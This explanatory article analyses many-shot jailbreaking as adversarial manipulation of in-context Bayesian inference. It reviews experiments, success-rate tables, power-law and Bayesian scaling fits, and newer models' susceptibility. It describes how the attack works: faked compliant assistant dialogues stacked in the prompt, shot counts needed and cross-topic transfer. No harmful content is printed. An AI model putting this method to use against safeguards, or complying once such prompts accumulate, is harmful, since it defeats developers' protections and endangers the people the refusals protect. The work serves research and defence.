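# Many-shot jailbreaking as adversarial manipulation of in-context Bayesian inference

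## Language models, learning from examples in the prompt, and Bayes' rule

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on AI chat assistants. The attacker fills the prompt with many invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request at the end. A model that would have refused the request without the dialogues often complies. One explanation treats the model as a Bayesian reasoner, which assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. On this account, the dialogues are evidence that an adversary has chosen.

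### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write a reply, it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The context window is the stretch of text the model can take into account at one time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens; later models can fit whole books. All the information the model has about the current conversation is in this window. Its other abilities come from its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model.

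A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. These products quickly become tiny as answers get longer, so researchers work with logarithms. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability under the model, so a lower NLL means a more likely answer. An answer with probability 1 has an NLL of 0, one half gives 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6 and one in ten thousand gives 9.2. Pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, adjusts the model's weights to lower the average NLL of the next token over a very large body of text. NLL is also useful for tracking rare behaviour. If an answer's probability rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, its NLL halves, but someone who sampled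 a dozen replies would probably not see that answer.

Chat assistants work the same way. *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from the software company Hugging Face, explains that software turns a list of messages into a single sequence of tokens. Control tokens mark where each message begins and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant, or the system, whose messages hold the developer's standing instructions. Another marker at the end opens the assistant's turn, and without it some models continue the user's message. These role labels are a convention that the model learns in training. *Chat templates* shows two chat models derived from Mistral-7B that use different markers, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records similar differences across model families. A programmer can also write the start of the assistant's reply and let the model continue from there, so text under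 the assistant's label need not have come from the model.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text, and it will play an assistant if the text so far makes an assistant's reply the likely continuation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recall in *The Persona Selection Model* that Askell and colleagues made a rudimentary assistant in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Many-shot jailbreaking uses much the same technique to elicit harmful replies.

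Developers no longer rely on such prompts alone. In post-training, they adjust the model's weights using dialogues, to make helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones more likely. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic think post-training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, among the many that the model learned to portray in pretraining. They note that internal features found in a pretrained model usually carry over to the post-trained one, though they are unsure how complete their account is. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) adds that post-training uses comparatively little data and often changes the weights only modestly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of models, relays the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them.

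So a model that reliably refuses may still have most of what it would need to comply. This results from the usual order of training, which developers can change. The same survey describes models of 6.9 billion parameters whose developers built safety into pretraining, and these models resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on text about biological threats.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

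In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or a way of responding from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Suppose a prompt contains the film review "Tender, funny and over too soon" followed by the word "positive", then "I left after half an hour" followed by "negative", then a few more such pairs, and finally "Nothing I have seen this year comes close" with no label. A capable model will very probably continue with "positive", even though nobody stated the task. Each example, made up of a question and its answer, is called a shot.

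Brown and colleagues brought the term into general use. They tested GPT-3 with only an instruction ("zero-shot"), with one example ("one-shot"), and with as many examples as fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The gap between these settings often widened as models grew, so larger models seemed to make better use of their examples.

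In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model uses the examples in its prompt to learn a new task from scratch or to recognise patterns from its training. For film reviews, the second seems more likely. Training data from the internet contains many reviews with verdicts attached, so the examples may only indicate which familiar kind of document this is. Bayes' rule gives a precise way to state this idea.

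### Bayes' rule in log-odds form

Take two hypotheses, H₁ and H₀, and some data D. Bayes' rule relates their probabilities before and after the data:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₀ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₀)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₀)]

P(H₁) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence in question. P(H₁ | D) is the posterior, its probability after. The last ratio is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each hypothesis made the data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

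posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log-likelihood ratio

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. They are zero when the hypotheses are equally likely, positive when H₁ is more likely and negative when H₀ is. If D consists of several pieces that are independent given the hypothesis, their log-likelihood ratios add up.

For example, a box holds 100 coins, of which 99 are fair and one is biased to land heads with probability 0.75. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The prior odds that it is the biased coin are 1 to 99, or −4.60 in natural log-odds. A head is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as probable with the biased coin as with a fair one, so each head adds ln 1.5 = 0.41 to the log-odds. A tail is half as probable with the biased coin, so each tail subtracts 0.69. If every toss lands heads, the figures are as follows.

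| Heads in a row | Log-odds for "biased" | Probability that the coin is biased | Probability that the next toss is heads | NLL of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1% | 50.3% | 0.69 |
| 5 | −2.57 | 7% | 51.8% | 0.66 |
| 10 | −0.54 | 37% | 59.2% | 0.52 |
| 15 | 1.49 | 82% | 70.4% | 0.35 |
| 20 | 3.51 | 97% | 74.3% | 0.30 |

The log-odds rise in a straight line. The probability that the coin is biased barely changes at first, rises quickly around the twelfth head, where "biased" becomes more likely than "fair", and then levels off near 1. The prediction for the next toss lags in the same way, because it averages the two coins' predictions, weighted by each coin's current probability.

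The prior matters less than one might expect. If only one coin in ten thousand were biased, the prior would be about a hundred times smaller, but the run of heads needed to make "biased" the more likely explanation would grow only from 12 to 23. A low prior delays the conclusion by a fixed number of tosses, but if the tosses keep favouring the same coin, they will eventually outweigh any prior above zero. Independence matters much more, because a reasoner who hears about the same toss twice and counts it twice will become too sure.

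### In-context learning as inference over a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, apply this reasoning to prompts. They suppose that each pretraining document was generated by first drawing a hidden concept and then drawing text given that concept. Their running example is the encyclopaedia biography, which tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. No token labels the text as a biography, but a model that infers this from the opening sentences will predict the later ones better, and pretraining rewards better prediction. The model therefore learns to infer the hidden concept as it lowers its NLL, even though no one set out to teach it this.

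Now give the model a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". If the examples point to the biography concept, "Polish" is the natural continuation. Written as a sum, the prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ over concepts c of p(output | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt)

which is the same weighted average as in the coin table, with concepts in place of coins. The second factor is the posterior over concepts. As examples accumulate it should gather on the concept that they share, here c₀, and the model will then behave as if it had learned the task.

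There is a difficulty in the way, and most of the proof deals with it. Real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a prompt made of stacked examples is improbable text under every concept, and the joins between examples add noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues therefore compare each rival concept c with c₀ through the average log-likelihood ratio per example,

r(c) = (1/n) × log [p(prompt | c) / p(prompt | c₀)]

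where n is the number of examples. A rival's weight in the prediction, relative to c₀, is proportional to its prior times exp(n × r(c)). If r(c) settles at some negative value, this weight shrinks to nothing as n grows. The condition for that is a contest between signal and noise. Each token inside an example favours c₀ over the rival by some average amount (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, in the language of information theory), and the total over the example's k tokens has to exceed the error terms from the starts and the joins. When that holds for every rival, the theorem says that in the limit of infinitely many examples the model's top answer is the best one available. Longer examples help, since they contain more tokens and no more joins.

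The theorem has conditions that matter when applying it to a commercial chatbot. It assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, that the concept behind the prompt is one of those behind the pretraining data, and that c₀ rules out none of the tokens and steps in the prompt. It also describes only the limit as the number of examples grows, so it does not predict how fast the answer improves between the fifth example and the fiftieth.

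To test whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset), from five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves through unseen states according to fixed transition probabilities and emits a token at each step. Each state in GINC pairs an entity (like Einstein) with a property (like nationality), and a ten-by-ten table maps the pair to a token. Within a document, the entity changes slowly and the property changes quickly. The concept is the pattern in which one property follows another. The training set had 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens, each generated from one of the five concepts with equal probability. The test prompts contained 0 to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each.

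Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples, both for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and for LSTMs, an older type. With 64 examples of the greatest length and the smallest vocabulary, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 12-layer transformer 81% and an LSTM 96%. When the researchers pretrained on a single concept, extra examples no longer helped. In-context learning also failed after pretraining on random transitions, which included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, and with prompts from concepts outside the original five. These failures are the most persuasive part of the work because they link the ability to the mixture of hidden concepts, as the theory predicts.

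Other results from GINC are less clear-cut. Xie and colleagues report that a 16-layer transformer did better than a 12-layer one at equal pretraining loss (85% against 81%), but the error bars overlap. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, whereas order doesn't affect the coin sum. In some settings the model did worse with a few examples than with none, until more examples made up the loss. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout interferes with the model's predictions at first.

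Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, later trained small models on GINC. Only models with at least three layers learned from examples in the prompt. The researchers fitted a Bayesian formula to the learning curves and got priors that were noisy but roughly equal across the five concepts, consistent with how the data were generated.

Evidence from full-sized models is more indirect. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-3 on completing short passages. Its accuracy was 69.8% with five examples, 69.6% with the same five repeated, and 71.4% with ten different ones. Repetition didn't help, as expected of a reasoner that doesn't count the same evidence twice, though the differences are small. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment on 12 models and 26 datasets in which researchers replaced the correct labels in the examples with random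 ones. Performance barely fell. It fell by up to 16 points when they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences or the labels with random words. Ordinary supervised learning could not learn the task from random labels. But if the examples mainly help the model identify a task it already knows, then the topic, format and set of possible labels are also evidence, and randomizing the labels leaves them intact.

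The same post reports a case that fits the theory badly. GPT-3 learned an artificial scheme that maps sports to animals and vegetables to sports, which it is very unlikely to have seen in pretraining, and there the pairing of inputs and outputs in the examples did matter. The post suggests that a concept may be a combination of several hidden variables, so a model can learn a new task by combining variables it already knows. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to pin down. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) counts any hidden information that helps with the prediction as a "concept". *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), which calls the account a prominent theory, lets the hidden variable range from a style of writing to the numerical parameters of a regression problem. Because so much can count as a concept, the Bayesian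 account is testable only once somebody specifies the hidden variable and works out how much each example should shift the model's estimate of it. Other researchers hold that in-context learning resembles gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used in training, or that the method varies with the task and the size of the model.

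## What many-shot jailbreaking is and what the experiments measured

The prompts in the studies described so far contained harmless examples: film reviews, short biographies and quiz questions. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same ability to learn from examples, but uses it to jailbreak the model. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker puts all the invented dialogues in a single prompt as examples, with the made-up replies under the assistant's label.

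Researchers had tried this with a handful of examples in 2023. They had little room for more, because context windows at the start of that year held about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. By the end of the year, some could hold several novels. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (NeurIPS 2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used the extra room to test hundreds of examples at once. According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company told other AI developers about the weakness before publishing and had already added some protections to its own systems.

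The basic attack requires an API, a programming interface that lets the sender write the earlier turns of a dialogue. Chat websites such as ChatGPT did not allow this.

### The behaviours and the two measures

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of behaviour. The first was giving help that AI developers' usage policies forbid, in four categories: violence and hatred, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The researchers used a model without safety training to write about 10,000 requests for such help, and checked 200 per category by hand. The second was answering yes/no personality questions in a way that shows an undesired trait, such as psychopathy or narcissism. The third was insulting the user. For this they used 568 ordinary questions and counted the attack as successful if the model insulted the person asking.

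These behaviours range from writing several paragraphs of content for a forbidden request to answering a personality question in one word. The insults are the odd case because the question contains nothing to refuse and only the manner of the reply is wrong. Explaining the attack only as a failure of refusals would leave them out.

The researchers measured the attack's success in two ways. One was the rate of harmful answers across many prompts. For the forbidden requests, Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, identified the harmful answers, using a prompt with about a dozen hand-labelled examples. Its labels matched human labels in about 98% of 2,000 cases.

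The other measure is the NLL of a harmful answer written in advance, averaged over many questions. It can show changes in the likelihood of answers too rare to appear in a count of replies, but it depends on the exact wording. A long answer has a high NLL even if the model is likely to comply, because it could comply in many other words. On the forbidden requests, the NLL was still in the hundreds at 64 shots, when 14% to 37% of Claude 2.0's sampled answers were harmful. The NLL translates directly into a probability of misbehaving for a yes/no question, but for long answers it shows little more than whether misbehavior is becoming more or less likely.

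### How the rate of harmful answers grew

These are the rates at which Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to the forbidden requests.

| Shots | Violence and hatred | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
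| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues report that the attack on Claude 2.0 does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. For the forbidden requests, the first claim is about right, but the second somewhat overstates the results. With 205 shots (nearly 70,000 tokens), the most in the table, more than half of the requests about violence still failed. The researchers saw no plateau up to that length. Discrimination may be an exception, as its success rate rose 31 points between 64 and 128 shots and only 3 between 128 and 205, though the second increase in shots was also proportionally smaller.

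The attack worked more consistently on the other two behaviours. The rate of insults passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at 256. On the personality questions, Claude 2.0 gave the undesired answer almost every time when the prompt contained more than 128 shots.

The personality questions also served to compare five models from four developers: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. Around 128 shots were enough to make all of them adopt the behaviour. Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens limited how many shots it could take. Google's models were not included because they did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate the NLL. This comparison is the main evidence that the weakness does not come from one company's training methods, but it measured one-word answers, which are presumably much easier to change than a detailed reply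 to a dangerous request.

### The power law

When Anil and colleagues plotted the NLL of the harmful answer against the number of shots, they found that the curves followed a power law:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

n is the number of shots. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the level it approaches as n grows without limit. Suppose the harmful answer is a single word. The table gives its NLL for four invented settings, with the matching probability in brackets.

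| Shots | C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 | C = 16, α = 0.5, K = 0 | C = 8, α = 0.25, K = 0 | C = 6, α = 0.5, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 (0.03%) | 16.0 (0.00001%) | 8.0 (0.03%) | 8.0 (0.03%) |
| 4 | 4.0 (1.8%) | 8.0 (0.03%) | 5.7 (0.35%) | 5.0 (0.7%) |
| 16 | 2.0 (14%) | 4.0 (1.8%) | 4.0 (1.8%) | 3.5 (3.0%) |
| 64 | 1.0 (37%) | 2.0 (14%) | 2.8 (5.9%) | 2.8 (6.4%) |
| 256 | 0.5 (61%) | 1.0 (37%) | 2.0 (14%) | 2.4 (9.3%) |

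With the settings in the first column, every fourfold increase in shots halves the NLL, and the attacker needs 256 shots to reach an NLL of 0.5. Doubling C raises that number to 1,024, and halving α instead raises it to 65,536. If K is 2, the NLL stays above 2 however many shots the attacker uses, so the probability of the harmful word stays below 14%.

If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

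log NLL = log C − α log n

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. That is why researchers call C the intercept and α the slope or exponent. The distinction matters for defence. Raising the intercept only makes the attacker write a longer prompt, and this was the main effect when Anil and colleagues tried further training as a remedy. A lower exponent, or a higher K, could put the attack out of reach.

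The law has some rough edges. It gives an infinite NLL at zero shots, whereas a real model gives the harmful answer some small probability without any examples. On the personality questions, the curves became straight only after enough shots. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a "bounded" version,

NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

where n_c is a further constant that marks roughly where the decline gets going. This stays finite at zero and fitted an older family of models well even at small n. As they acknowledge, a formula with an extra parameter may fit better for that reason alone. Both versions describe averages over many questions, so they leave open whether the model's answer to any single question shifts smoothly or all at once.

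### Results that an explanation has to fit

Many processes can produce a smooth curve, so finding one does little to distinguish between theories. The experiments that changed the prompt or the model are more informative.

Learning from harmless examples follows the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six ordinary benchmarks, including TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and LogiQA, a test of logical reading. The NLL of the correct answer fell as a power law on all six. They conclude that many-shot jailbreaking can be seen as a special case of in-context learning. This is a reasonable reading, though two curves can have the same shape and different causes. If it is right, a developer who removed the model's ability to learn from harmful examples might also damage its ability to learn from useful ones.

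Changing the prompt format shifted the intercept but barely changed the exponent, so the lines on the logarithmic plot stayed nearly parallel. In the tests with insults, the researchers swapped the user's and assistant's labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". If anything, these unfamiliar formats made the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used only the standard format.

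The model's internal activity suggests that it infers who is speaking partly from the pattern of the dialogue, not only from the official role labels. Anil and colleagues took 1,000 conversations and computed the average difference between the activity at the user's label and at the assistant's. They then replaced the labels with unrelated words and compared the activity at those words with this difference. Over the first few exchanges, the activity at each word came to resemble that of the role it stood for, even in conversations that opened with the assistant.

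The attack's success depends heavily on the range of topics in the examples. When the final question was about deception, the attack failed if every example came from the discrimination category, but examples from all the categories except deception worked as well as examples about deception. For most other topics, leaving out the target category weakened the attack, but the rate of harmful answers still rose steadily with the number of shots. An explanation therefore has to account for why varied examples carry over to a topic that none of them mentions, and why a large number of narrow ones do not.

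Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster, with higher exponents, and tended to need fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Anil and colleagues found this worrying because it suggests the attack could get easier as models improve.

An appendix to the same paper complicates the picture. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers fitted a formula in which the number of shots n and the number of parameters N each have their own term:

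NLL = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The second term replaces K. In this formula, a larger model has a lower floor but learns from examples at the same rate as a smaller one. The formula fitted TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, but not the psychopathy questions. The exponent therefore depends on model size only for some tasks.

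### Replications

A separate group within the same team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks, with GPT-4 as the judge. At 128 shots, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 in 31% of cases, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in HarmBench's published results. Combining it with other jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%. Examples from the same category as the final request also helped, particularly when there were few of them, which fits the finding about topics. Anil and colleagues call this an unofficial replication and warn that a low rate in one category shouldn't be taken as a sign of safety, because some categories supplied few examples.

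Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the power law again in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Four shots were mostly ineffective and 48 were highly effective. They used a different model and newly assembled data, although Panickssery had also worked on the original paper.

### How newer models fare

All the models in the founding experiment date from 2023. Evidence on their successors is scattered, and little of it uses the same measures.

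Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the testing of the new models, describes Opus 4 as "susceptible to jailbreaks with effort" and lists the many-shot attack among those that worked. Anthropic added that its core safety commitments rely mainly on protections outside the model, which this assessment did not test. So a year after the attack became public, training had not removed the weakness from the model.

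*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent rates of harmful answers. On HarmBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers about 10% of the time. The rates were much higher for two small open models, at 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. With 256 shots, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 10.7% and DeepSeek-V3 reached 12.1%. Both rates rose as the prompt got longer.

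Chen and colleagues' main results table lists 32 shots for every prompt, but elsewhere they report Llama's 63.5% at 64 shots and a rate for Qwen that rises from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256, so it is unclear how many shots were used on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing these rates with the 31% for Claude 2.0 is also unreliable, because a different model judged the answers. A low rate for this attack also doesn't mean that a model is hard to jailbreak. Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, succeeded against GPT-4o in 46% of cases on HarmBench and in all cases on another benchmark.

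Models that write out their reasoning before answering may be harder to sway. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini on math problems. The researchers told the model to ignore a marked stretch of text, which the attacker could fill. In one version, the attacker filled it with a many-shot attack meant to produce a wrong answer, such as 42 for every problem. The attack generally succeeded less often as the model spent more computation on reasoning, though in some settings the first small increase in reasoning made it succeed more often.

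That is encouraging, but these tasks had clear right answers and the model had explicit instructions about what to ignore. Requests for harmful help are often more ambiguous. When Zaremba and colleagues used a different attack on such requests, which searches automatically for new phrasings, the attack often found versions that did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably stop it.

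*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) covers newer models, but it tests jailbreaks in general. Attacks succeeded against the Claude models only at negligible rates, while the safety of some other leading models dropped sharply. These overall figures don't show how the success rate changes as a prompt grows from five examples to several hundred. A public curve comparable to the one for Claude 2.0 is hard to find for the frontier models of 2026, so it is uncertain whether newer models have a lower exponent or only a higher intercept.

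## The attack written as Bayesian updating

Two changes turn the coin example into a model of many-shot jailbreaking. First, the hidden fact is now the mode, meaning the kind of assistant that the text portrays. The assistant complies with harmful requests in the harmful mode and refuses them in the safe mode. Second, the tosses are no longer random, because the attacker writes every dialogue and so makes every toss land heads.

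### From the prior to the threshold

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, derive this two-mode model explicitly for jailbreaks. Before any examples, the harmful mode has a prior probability λ. On this account safety training makes λ small but never zero. The prompt then presents n dialogues, d₁ to dₙ. Applying Bayes' rule to one dialogue after another gives

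log [P(harmful | d₁…dₙ) / P(safe | d₁…dₙ)] = log [λ / (1 − λ)] + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

where the evidence from shot i is

eᵢ = log [P(dᵢ | d₁…dᵢ₋₁, harmful) / P(dᵢ | d₁…dᵢ₋₁, safe)]

A dialogue in which the assistant complies is more probable under the harmful mode, so its eᵢ is positive. The equation doesn't require the dialogues to be independent, because each probability is conditioned on the earlier dialogues. If the tenth dialogue nearly copies the ninth, it is highly probable under both modes, so e₁₀ is close to zero.

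To get a formula that is easy to use, suppose that every shot carries the same evidence e, and write L₀ for the prior log-odds. After n shots the log-odds are L₀ + ne. The two modes are equally likely when this sum is zero, which happens at

n* = −L₀ / e

If the prior is 1 in 10,000, L₀ is −9.21, and if each shot adds 0.1 of evidence, n* is 9.21/0.1, or about 92 shots. Evidence of 0.1 is very weak, since the harmful mode makes each dialogue only about 1.1 times as probable as the safe mode does. The table follows the calculation, assuming a one-word harmful answer that the harmful mode always gives and the safe mode never gives.

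| Shots | Log-odds of the harmful mode | Probability of the harmful mode | NLL of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.21 | 0.01% | 9.21 |
| 32 | −6.01 | 0.2% | 6.01 |
| 64 | −2.81 | 5.7% | 2.87 |
| 92 | −0.01 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 128 | 3.59 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 256 | 16.39 | almost 100% | 0.0000001 |

Real modes are unlikely to be so clear-cut. A mostly safe assistant sometimes slips, and a harmful one sometimes declines or answers uselessly. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each mode its own probability of producing a harmful answer, p_h and p_s, and average them:

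P(harmful answer) = p_s + (p_h − p_s) × P(harmful mode | prompt)

The rate of harmful answers now starts near p_s and levels off at p_h, which may be well below 100%. Both p_h and p_s are assumed to be the same for every request, which simplifies the algebra but causes problems when the examples and the final request are about different topics.

### Where the simplest version fails

The model correctly implies that a few examples will achieve little and that a long prompt can overcome a strong initial preference for refusing. But the curve has the wrong shape. In the table, the NLL falls by about half between 32 and 64 shots and by a factor of about a hundred between 64 and 128. Under the power law that Anil and colleagues measured, with no floor, every doubling of the shots divides the NLL by the same factor.

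Their figures for Claude 2.0 show the same mismatch. On requests about illegal or regulated goods, the log-odds of a harmful answer rose by about 0.04 per shot between 32 and 64 shots, but by only about 0.008 per shot between 64 and 205. If the rate of harmful answers tracks the probability of the harmful mode, each later example counted about a fifth as much as each earlier one. A ceiling on the rate (a p_h below 100%) could explain some of the slowdown, as could averaging over requests with different thresholds.

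A Bayesian account therefore needs more than a prior and a fixed amount of evidence per shot. The published versions differ mainly in what they add.

### A scaling law with a prior in it

Arora and colleagues derived a formula for the whole learning curve. For two modes it reads

P(next harmful answer) = [ρ₊ P₊^(κn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(κn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(κn) + ρ₋ P₋^(κn)]

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the harmful and safe modes, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the harmful answer under each mode. With κ = 1, ρ₊ = 0.01, P₊ = 0.75 and P₋ = 0.5, the formula reproduces the coin table exactly. The evidence per shot is κ × ln(P₊/P₋). Unlike the basic power law, the curve starts at a finite height, and its NLL levels off at −ln P₊.

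The derivation treats all the examples as identical, as if the attacker pasted in the same dialogue n times, so the formula cannot represent the order of the examples, their range of topics, or the difference between a new example and a repeated one. Arora and colleagues point out that a power law for average behaviour makes the same simplification.

The coefficient κ (K in their notation, and unrelated to the floor of the power law) measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. Arora and colleagues added it because a model reads token by token and because some examples are more informative than others. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the fitted value was between 0.026 and 0.067 on three sets of personality questions and 0.035 on harmful requests. At those values, it takes roughly 15 to 40 examples to supply the evidence that the formula without κ would assign to one.

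Without such a discount, the attack should be far easier than it is. Suppose a safe assistant complies with one harmful request in a thousand, and a harmful assistant nearly always complies. A single compliant reply would add 6.9 to the log-odds that the assistant is harmful, and two would outweigh a prior of 1 in 10,000. With κ at 0.035, it takes 38 compliant replies. So the fitted law has the form of Bayes' rule, but the model it describes updates much less on each example than the rule requires.

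To test the law, Arora and colleagues compared it with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve. They divided the error in predicted probabilities by the average probability, so 0.05 means an error of about 5% of the average.

| Law | GINC, fitted to the whole curve | GINC, forecast from the first 5% | Seven real models, fitted to the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
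| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

On the synthetic GINC data, all four formulas fitted the complete curves about equally well, but the Bayesian law was best at forecasting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Forecasting is a harder test than fitting. For example, a version of the Bayesian law with many more free parameters fitted the full curves as well as any other formula but had the worst forecasting error, 0.182.

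But the Bayesian law's lead depends on how much of each curve is used for the forecast. When the laws were fitted to the first 10%, the power law made better forecasts for the 8-, 12- and 16-layer models, and the Bayesian law kept its lead only for the two smallest. The four laws were almost indistinguishable when fitted to half the curve.

Arora and colleagues also tested seven real chat models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on personality questions, common-sense and logic questions, and harmful requests from HarmBench. The logistic curve had the lowest average error, and the gap between it and the Bayesian law was statistically significant. The Bayesian law had slightly lower error than the two power laws, but those differences were not statistically significant.

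The errors behind these averages also differ widely between tasks. The Bayesian law's error ranged from 0.008 to 0.11 on the personality questions. On HarmBench it ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the average probability. The other laws mostly did as badly. Dividing by the average makes errors look worse when the probabilities are small, which may account for part of the difference between tasks. The evidence is still weakest on the requests that matter most for safety, and for those the researchers measured only the probability of a stock opening phrase, not of a complete harmful answer.

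Arora and colleagues consider their results compatible with a Bayesian account, but they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because other formulas fit equally well.

### Evidence that accumulates more slowly than the shots

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, deal directly with the declining value of later examples. In their formula, the log-odds of the target persona after N shots are

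log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the prior log-odds, and γ sets the overall strength of the evidence. The term am represents an intervention of strength m on the model's internals. If α is zero, evidence grows in proportion to the number of shots, as in the simple two-mode model. If α is 0.5, it takes four times as many shots to double the evidence.

They reach this form in two steps. For yes/no personality questions, each answer that fits the persona adds a fixed amount of evidence for it over the alternative, so the total evidence grows in proportion to N. They then multiply the total by a discount of N^(−α), chosen to match the power laws that earlier studies found. The slowdown is therefore an assumption taken from the data, and the Bayesian part of the theory does not explain it.

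The slowdown changes how much protection a low prior gives. Setting the log-odds to zero, with no internal intervention, gives a threshold of

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The next table compares steady evidence of 0.1 per shot with evidence that grows as the square root of the number of shots (α = 0.5). Both settings are invented, and they give the same threshold for a prior of 1 in 10,000.

| Prior of the harmful mode | Threshold with steady evidence | Threshold with square-root growth |
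|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 46 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 in 1 million | 138 | 207 |
| 1 in 100 million | 184 | 368 |

If every shot adds the same amount of evidence, the attacker needs another 46 shots for each hundredfold cut in the prior. That number rises with each cut if the total evidence grows only as the square root of the number of shots. A low prior may therefore protect a model better than the coin example suggests, though it still doesn't make the attack impossible.

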